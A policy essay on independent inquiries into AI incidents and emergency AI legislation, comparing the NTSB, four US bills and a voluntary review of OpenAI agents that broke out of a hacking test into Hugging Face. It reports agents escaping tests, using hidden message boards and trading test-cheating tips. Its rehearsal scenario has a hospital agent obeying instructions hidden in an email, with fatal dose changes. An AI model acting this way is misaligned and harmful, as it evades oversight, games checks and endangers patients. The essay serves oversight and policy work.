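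In a recent case, the board published evidence within weeks, well before it named a probable cause. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two days later, the board's chair told reporters that the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. A preliminary report on 6 February presented evidence that the four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. In June 2025 the board named the probable cause as Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. Congress had already required 25-hour recorders in May 2024, as the NTSB had recommended since 2018.

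One rule would limit this model's use for AI-linked attacks. If the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a crash may have been a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. Under a similar rule for AI, a safety board would lead in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where nobody intended the harm, but the FBI would lead in the invented Ohio case because two brothers ordered the attack. A jury could convict the brothers without anyone explaining why the AI agent obeyed, so the safety board would need a right to see the FBI's evidence.

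### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered a cybersecurity version of the NTSB in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board the following February. Its fifteen members were government officials and security experts from private companies. The board couldn't subpoena anyone, and Congress did not act on the department's request to give it that power.

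The board completed three reviews. The first, in July 2022, covered a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and the second examined Lapsus$, a group of young hackers. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, but it never reviewed that case.

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its third and most important review in April 2024. It examined how Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had also published a theory of how the hackers got the key, later found no evidence for it, and corrected it only after the board asked repeatedly. In June Microsoft's president told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility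 for every issue in the report.

The Microsoft review shows that a board without subpoena power can still produce harsh findings if the company cooperates. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, since the federal government is a major customer. An AI company with few public contracts would have less to lose by refusing. Having industry experts on the board also created conflicts of interest, and the deputy chair, a Google executive, did not take part in the review.

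In January 2025, as President Trump took office, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including this board. The board never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies. A board that Congress had created by statute would have been harder to end, but it could still have come under pressure. Four months later, Trump dismissed the vice-chairman of the NTSB, which is such a board.

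### Three researchers at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in was the first prominent test of an outside inquiry into an AI incident. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Two days at first, then two more visits, six days in all |
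| Payment | None, but OpenAI gave free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose |
| Questions | Seven, fixed at the outset, including one that OpenAI added |
| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, the messages agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Editing | OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but the researchers could tell readers whether the redactions mattered |

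The questions covered what the agents did and, judging by their written reasoning, why. Wijk and colleagues could not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked. The period covered also excluded some events that OpenAI had disclosed. Its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues noted that OpenAI published its own report without showing it to them first, and that checking its claims was outside their remit.

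The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own staff could not use it either. This made the model safer to keep, but outside researchers could not test whether it would behave the same way again.

The team also had too many transcripts to read unaided. Three people with six days each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. So the team had AI agents do most of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

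The researchers found that the AI agents reading the transcripts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The team saw no sign of deliberate deception but was not confident it would have noticed any. Another inquiry could reduce this risk by using a different company's model and having people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

### The dispute over independence

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported objections to these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry where the wreckage is gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told OpenAI he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

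Wildeford's comparison is partly fair. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system its agents used to communicate, which erased their earlier messages. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date. But OpenAI still had the main model, and when the researchers pointed out gaps, the company tripled their planned time on site and gave them more than four times as many transcripts as they had started with.

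The narrow scope did more harm than the short visits. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German programming wiki to trade tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI had not disclosed this, although unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. An inquiry allowed to ask about a wider pattern might have found it. Instead, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, pieced it together from the wiki's public pages.

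In August, a commentary in Fortune argued that no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed such incidents if the companies had kept quiet. The wiki case shows that volunteers can sometimes do so, but only when agents leave traces on a public website.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR need companies' goodwill to keep their access. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to investigate for as long as they needed. Wijk and colleagues partly conceded the point, writing that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that a developer might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents if the experience went badly. This concern influenced some of their choices while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

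Their defence is reasonable while inquiries remain voluntary. As Platformer noted, nothing required OpenAI to make this much detail public, and the public would have learned less if insisting on a harsher inquiry had meant there was none. But the defence is also a strong argument for making inquiries compulsory. An airline can't refuse an NTSB investigation, so the investigators don't have to worry that harsh findings will keep them out of the next one.

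### What a full inquiry would need

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating serious AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks outside researchers need:

- permission to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
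- complete transcripts, or the test environments needed to reconstruct what happened
- interviews with staff
- permission to search the training data automatically, for example to count similar incidents during training

METR also wants the most thorough inquiries to include experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

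OpenAI granted the interviews and most of the transcripts, but neither of the other two items. Those two matter most for explaining why a model misbehaved, and are the closest equivalent to the wreckage in a crash investigation. Giving investigators access to them is risky, because a model that has broken out of one test could break out of another. Investigators could run the model on machines with no outside connection and have the company's engineers present, as the NTSB does when it tests a damaged engine.

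### What Anthropic offered METR

Anthropic offered better terms in September 2026, when METR began investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models had got out of control during tests. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station, the agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended if both sides agreed. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. In a letter, Representative Casar's office urged Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full and objected that the company had withheld information from members of Congress.

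In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to press reports, Anthropic could not veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026) but could require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

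The right to redact turned out to matter more than the right to veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. They had seen only one internal report. METR then had much deeper access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

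Anthropic's reason may be good, but readers can't check it. Legislators need someone other than the company to decide what is redacted, and they need a confidential full version for a few members and staff. They could also subpoena the investigators. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* expected any congressional investigation of AI companies to subpoena METR. A private confidentiality agreement generally does not block a congressional subpoena. But if companies came to expect subpoenas, they would probably show invited researchers less.

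### What legislators would have, and when

The table counts from the day the public learns that an AI system was involved. For the METR and Redwood inquiry, that was 21 July 2026, when OpenAI said the agents were its own. The other column assumes that Congress had already created an AI safety board with the NTSB's powers.

| Day | A board like the NTSB | An inquiry on OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
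| 10 | Control of the logs and a saved copy of the model. Public briefings on which system was involved and when, without a cause. | The first two-day visit has just ended, and nothing is public. |
| 30 | A short preliminary report of checked facts, including what is missing. | The visits are over, but the report comes out on day 36. |
| 365 | Most of the evidence, perhaps a public hearing, and a draft or final report with recommendations. Many NTSB inquiries take longer than a year. | Nothing more, unless the company invites the researchers back. |

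The voluntary inquiry was nearly as fast as the board would have been, and its 91-page report had far more detail than a typical NTSB preliminary report. The report is best read as a good preliminary report with no final report to follow. The board's advantage comes later, when legislators want to know whether the training, the safeguards or the company's decisions caused the harm. An AI board might be slower than the NTSB because it couldn't draw on decades of similar accidents.

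Even a fast board would report too late for some laws. Congress authorised military force just a week after 9/11, for instance. But a preliminary report on day 30 could have informed the PATRIOT Act and the aviation security law.

### Terms to settle in the first week

Since the United States has no AI safety board, an aide dealing with the invented Ohio attack would have to improvise. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked Congress to open its own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A committee can subpoena a company, which the researchers at OpenAI could not do, but its members also want to win arguments and elections. It could instead use the threat of a subpoena to get the AI company to accept an outside technical team on these terms:

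1. **Appointment.** The committee's chair and its senior member from the other party choose the team together. The company lends engineers but does not choose investigators. If it insists on appointing them, its board should do so rather than its managers. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI what part its board's safety committee had played in overseeing the July investigation.

2. **Evidence.** The team works from the outside keeper's copy and can ask for more. It publishes a list of every request the company refuses.

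3. **Scope.** The company may add questions but not remove any. The team can follow the evidence to earlier or later dates, and to other incidents with the same model.

4. **Blame.** The team explains causes, including bad decisions, and leaves guilt and compensation to the courts. In Ohio it would also need the FBI's agreement on which witnesses it may approach before the brothers' trial.

5. **Editing.** The company gets two days to propose redactions, and only to protect security, personal data or trade secrets. A retired judge decides, and the published report marks each cut with the reason for it.

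6. **Money.** Congress pays for the team's time and computing. Analysing the Hugging Face transcripts used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, and a team that depends on the company for this has to worry about losing it.

7. **Dates.** The team briefs the committee on day 10, publishes the facts it has checked on day 30 and reports on causes by day 365, even if some questions are still open.

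## Drafting the law and rehearsing the response

An inquiry that reports on the causes a year after an attack is too late to inform a law that Congress passes within two months. Legislators who want that law to be good have to write most of it before the attack.

Officials who lack a suitable law tend to use one written for another purpose. In June 2026, after learning of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department told the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a law institute at New York University, notes that the department used its export-control powers before the government's own testing process could have started. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not reliably check users'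 nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month. A law written for such cases could have let it order a fix for the one weakness.

### Fix one gap now and the rest later

In the first weeks after an AI-linked attack, legislators may know little more than that a company nearly lost its records or that a model is still running. A short law can require companies to preserve their records and let an official halt a model that is still doing harm. Rules on testing and liability can wait until investigators report their findings.

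Agencies also need time to hire people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a proposed requirement to test AI models before release would be only as strong as the staff and tools of CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests them. The proposal also relies on private assessors, who would have to start from scratch. Because there are only about five leading developers, government testers might be faster and more independent. Congress is unlikely to choose well between private and government testers in two weeks.

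The danger of waiting is that the second law may never come. Nothing happened when Homeland Security missed its deadline for the ammonium nitrate rules. In 1984, by contrast, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hazardous waste by fixed dates, and banned untreated waste from landfills automatically if the agency was late. The agency finished the last large group of standards on the day of the deadline in May 1990. A two-stage AI law could bar companies from releasing models above a certain size without an outside evaluation if the testing rules aren't final in 18 months. Companies would then have a reason to help finish the rules.

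### What should set off an emergency power

If a law let ministers act after any "AI-linked" attack, they could act even when the attacker had only asked a chatbot for a street market's opening hours. Deaths, injuries and financial losses are harder to exaggerate than a link to AI, but a threshold based on harm would exclude near misses and incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody. Drafters can add a few specific events that count without any injury, such as an agent breaking into a system that nobody told it to enter.

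The power should also match what the AI system did.

| Level that investigators have confirmed | Order that fits |
|---|---|
| Incidental use | Keep the records |
| Material help | Block that kind of answer, and look for other users who received it |
| Execution under human direction | Suspend the accounts, or disable the ability that the agent used |
| Action nobody intended | Stop the model, including copies that the company uses internally |

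Confirming a suspicion takes time, and an agent may be doing damage meanwhile. Officials should therefore be able to order easily reversible steps, such as suspending an account, on suspicion alone. They should need a finding from a technical body outside the ministry, or clear evidence that the harm is continuing, before stopping a model that hospitals depend on.

### Expiry dates

The PATRIOT Act's sunset clauses did little to check section 215 while its main use was secret, so an expiry date needs a review that informs legislators. At least two months before the renewal vote, an independent body should publish how often officials used the power and how they interpreted its wording. If it doesn't publish the review, the power should expire on schedule, without an extension.

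Each order also needs its own expiry date. Otherwise, a law that lasts three years could allow a shutdown order that nobody ever has to reconsider.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a stricter sunset in a 2004 article, *The Emergency Constitution*, and a 2006 book, *Before the Next Attack*. He was mainly concerned with the power to detain terrorism suspects on weak evidence. The president could use such powers alone for only a week or two. Congress could then continue them for about two months by a simple majority. Extending them for another two months would require 60 per cent, the two months after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent.

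In a chamber of 100, 41 members could end the emergency at the first of these higher thresholds, and 21 could end it from the 80 per cent stage onwards. A president who wanted to retain the powers would have to keep persuading opponents. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension needs a majority of the National Assembly and later ones need 60 per cent. Under American law a president can renew a national emergency every year without a vote, and the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

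Ackerman's rule would have made the PATRIOT Act harder to renew. The House approved the first long renewal in December 2005 by 251 votes to 174, or 59 per cent, and the 2011 renewal by 250 to 153, or 62 per cent. Section 215 might therefore have ended in 2006. But members might have voted differently if they had known the threshold, and the NSA had previously collected phone records without Section 215.

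There are several objections:

- A small minority could end a power while the danger was still real, or demand something unrelated for its votes.
- Legislators rarely vote no when people are most frightened. The Senate passed the PATRIOT Act almost unanimously. David Cole, a law professor who replied to Ackerman in the same journal, thought he trusted legislatures too much and courts too little.
- Presidents could declare a new emergency after each new attack and start again at a simple majority. With AI incidents arriving every few weeks, this could make the thresholds meaningless.
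- One Congress can't bind the next by ordinary law. A later majority could repeal the rule, although a standing rule of each house would at least force members to do so openly.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits a power to halt AI models, because officials should rarely need that power for long. It would be a bad way to run a testing agency, which could not recruit engineers if it might close every two months.

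### Courts, researchers and open models

The AI Kill Switch Act and the original FRONTIER Act differ sharply on a company's right to object. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary of homeland security to reconsider a shutdown order, which stays in force during the review. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The order has no end date, but the company can also challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill requires the company to warn its users but gives a hospital that relies on the model no way to object.

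The July version of the bill, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would have let a developer challenge the order at a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have had to justify it, and then in court. Congress would have received every order. The section would also have been the government's only means of restricting a leading model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have discouraged officials from improvising with other laws. These safeguards are better, and the revised bill should keep them.

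The Kill Switch Act does more to protect small developers. It covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year and offer it through a hosted or similar service. Its threshold for a covered system is $100 million worth of computing. It also exempts anyone who provides a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Most universities, start-ups and open-model developers would therefore have no duties under the Act.

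Open-weight models from a large company are a harder case. The company can't shut down a copy on somebody else's computer, so requiring it to be able to do so would amount to banning open-weight releases. Legislators who want such a ban should debate it as one, and should remember that Hugging Face's staff needed an open model to analyse the attack on their company.

Researchers who test commercial chatbots for dangerous answers may violate the companies' terms of use. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a legal safe harbour for them. After an attack, these researchers could help check a company's claim that it has fixed its model. Attackers could pretend to be researchers, so the safe harbour should protect only people who report their findings promptly and don't use them against anyone.

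### The four American bills

Four federal proposals were under discussion in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the revised FRONTIER Act from Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the draft SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

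| Bill | When the government could step in | Who checks the models | What it would leave out after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a listed incident, such as unintended conduct that kills ten people or costs $100 million | Nobody beforehand | Testing, and any duty to notice that a model has escaped |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | When a model is dangerous | Independent organisations | Binding federal safety standards |
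| MONITOR Act | Before release, which needs approval | Independent organisations | Possibly prototypes that a company never releases |
| SAFE AI Act draft | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous, before or after release | Government staff inside the company | Most of its own duties, for the first 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the two-stage approach. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once and delay most other measures for 18 months. That delay is reasonable for rules that need new staff, but not for a duty to keep logs, which companies could start doing in a week. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could have used the liability provision, but the family of someone killed by a bomber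 who got chemistry advice from a chatbot probably could not, because the model took no action against the victim.

Licensing under the MONITOR Act would give the most control over a new model. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had favoured independent monitors inside AI companies, who could see more than a reviewer examining a finished product. Companies could also challenge an American licensing rule on free-speech grounds, arguing that a model's output is protected expression.

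On the evidence so far, none of the four has an effective sunset clause. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and Hashim and colleagues mention no expiry date in the other three.

### Which bill legislators would reach for

If an AI agent killed people, Congress would probably turn to the Kill Switch Act. The bill is only 15 pages long and has sponsors from both parties and a title anyone can understand. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Lieu again called for the bill to be passed on 6 August, citing further break-ins by AI agents.

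The bill may not cover the two events that Lieu's office said it addressed, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the problems with Anthropic's models in June. A listed incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke in, so the company could argue that the bill didn't apply. The government would answer that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment. In June, the worry was that people could get around a safeguard, which is not on the bill's list of incidents.

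The bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI said the agents were its own, which may explain the poor fit. Adding one sentence to specify that a test ends when a model leaves its test environment would fix the larger problem.

If a bomber used a chatbot to learn chemistry, a shutdown power would help little, and legislators should look to the testing provisions in the other three bills. If a model again escaped from a company's own tests, the SAFE AI Act would fit best, because it covers models before they are used internally. It has one Republican sponsor so far.

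### The case against having a text ready

A bill drafted before an attack can include provisions that have little to do with it. The Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, was 269 pages long, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Its provisions included a study of content moderation and disclosure of AI-related layoffs, along with a temporary override of state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful overall as written. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft also combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

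A draft can improve a lot if its sponsors publish it early. If an attack had happened in June, Congress might have passed the full 269-page draft. Instead, according to Capitol Releases, the sponsors spent seven weeks taking out the core provisions and narrowing the override of state laws. By December, Trahan's bill no longer overrode stronger state laws.

Preparing can also look like waiting for a disaster. Opponents would readily quote a memo titled "After the attack", and victims' families might reasonably be disgusted by it. The best response is to introduce the bill now and try to pass it. Trahan said in July that Congress "needs to act before the next major incident". The file should not include any proposal that its sponsors would be embarrassed to defend before an attack.

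A subtler drawback is that people with a finished bill have a reason to see every attack as an example of the problem it addresses. They can guard against this by publishing with the bill a list of attacks it would not have prevented. Such a list would have improved Lieu's bill.

On balance, the case for preparing a draft law in advance is stronger. Somebody will produce a text in the first week after an attack anyway, and one that critics have had a year to read is less likely to contain surprises. But the objections are good reasons to keep the draft short and public.

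### Rehearsing

An exercise is useful only if people act on what they learn. In July 2004 officials worked through the response to a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. FEMA then postponed follow-up sessions for lack of money, and the plans were still unfinished when Katrina struck the next summer. The organiser should therefore book the follow-up meeting before the exercise begins.

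A rehearsal for an AI-linked attack needs about ten people and one day.

| Role | Who plays it | What only they know at first | What they must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | An official who could sign an emergency order, and a legislative aide | What the law allows, and what party leaders want | The order and the bill |
| Company | An incident manager and a lawyer | The logs, including an embarrassing one | A public statement, and a reply to the police |
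| Investigator | A detective and an outside AI specialist | Physical evidence, which arrives in pieces | A level of involvement, with a stated confidence |
| Press | A working or retired reporter | A tip from an employee | A headline for each day |

Only the controller of the exercise knows what happened, and gives each player their information in sealed envelopes. Ten minutes of play might represent a day. The reporter may question anyone, and everyone sees the headlines. Another player should run a service that depends on the AI model, because officials easily forget the people harmed by a shutdown. Players write down each decision and their reasons for it, because they tend to remember their judgment as better than it was.

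### One attack, day 0 to day 90

Suppose one Saturday in October 2027 the pharmacy system of a hospital group in Pennsylvania starts changing patients' doses of a blood thinner. Nurses catch most of the errors, but fourteen patients die. The hospitals use an AI agent to keep the system up to date, and its log shows that it made the changes. Only the exercise controller knows that a dismissed contractor hid instructions in a supplier's email, and that the agent read and followed them.

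In the exercise, Congress has already passed an emergency power that can be used only after ten deaths. An order under that power lasts 14 days and a court can renew it, but after 60 days only Congress can extend it. A separate bill on keeping records and reporting incidents is ready but has not passed.

| Day | What people learn | Decision due | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent changed the doses | Disconnect it in the affected hospitals and start the three-day evidence plan | Shutting the model down everywhere, including hospitals with no backup |
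| 1 | A reporter has the product's name | The government confirms only what the log shows | The company blames the hospitals' settings before it has read the log |
| 3 | Coroners confirm fourteen deaths | Order the company to stop all its agents from editing doses, and leave their other functions running | Choosing the harshest order because the law allows it |
| 7 | Senators want to add identity checks to the records bill | Keep the bill to one subject | Accepting a popular clause to gain votes |
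| 10 | Investigators think it likely that nobody intended the harm, with low confidence | Brief the committee, and schedule a hearing | Repeating "likely" and dropping "low confidence" |
| 14 | The specialist finds the hidden instructions, and the order is about to expire | Correct the finding within a day, tell the bill's sponsors, and ask the court to renew the order until the agent ignores commands in emails | Defending the old story because sponsors have used it in speeches |
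| 30 | The investigators publish the facts they have checked | Vote on the records bill | Adding rules about causes that nobody has established |
| 60 | The company has fixed the agent, and a specialist has tested the fix | Let the emergency order end | Extending it just in case |
| 70 | Coverage has faded | Set a date for a second bill on hospital backups and testing, with a default if Congress misses it | Pushing everything through before people lose interest |
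| 90 | The first preservation requests run out | Check that the renewals went out, and publish what each order achieved | Disbanding the team before the report on causes |

The day 3 order is good even though the government is wrong about the cause, because it addresses what the agent did to patients, which is recorded in the log. An order based on a theory of the model's motives would have lost its basis on day 14. The agent followed instructions in a stranger's email, and other hospitals may use the same product, so the case is more than an ordinary crime, though the contractor's arrest will tempt legislators to treat it as one.

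A month later the group should run the exercise again with one envelope changed, so that the email turns out to be harmless and the fault lies in how the company trained the agent. The players should make similar decisions on day 3, when the evidence is the same, but very different ones after day 14. If their decisions are the same in both runs, they are following the draft law without looking at the evidence.
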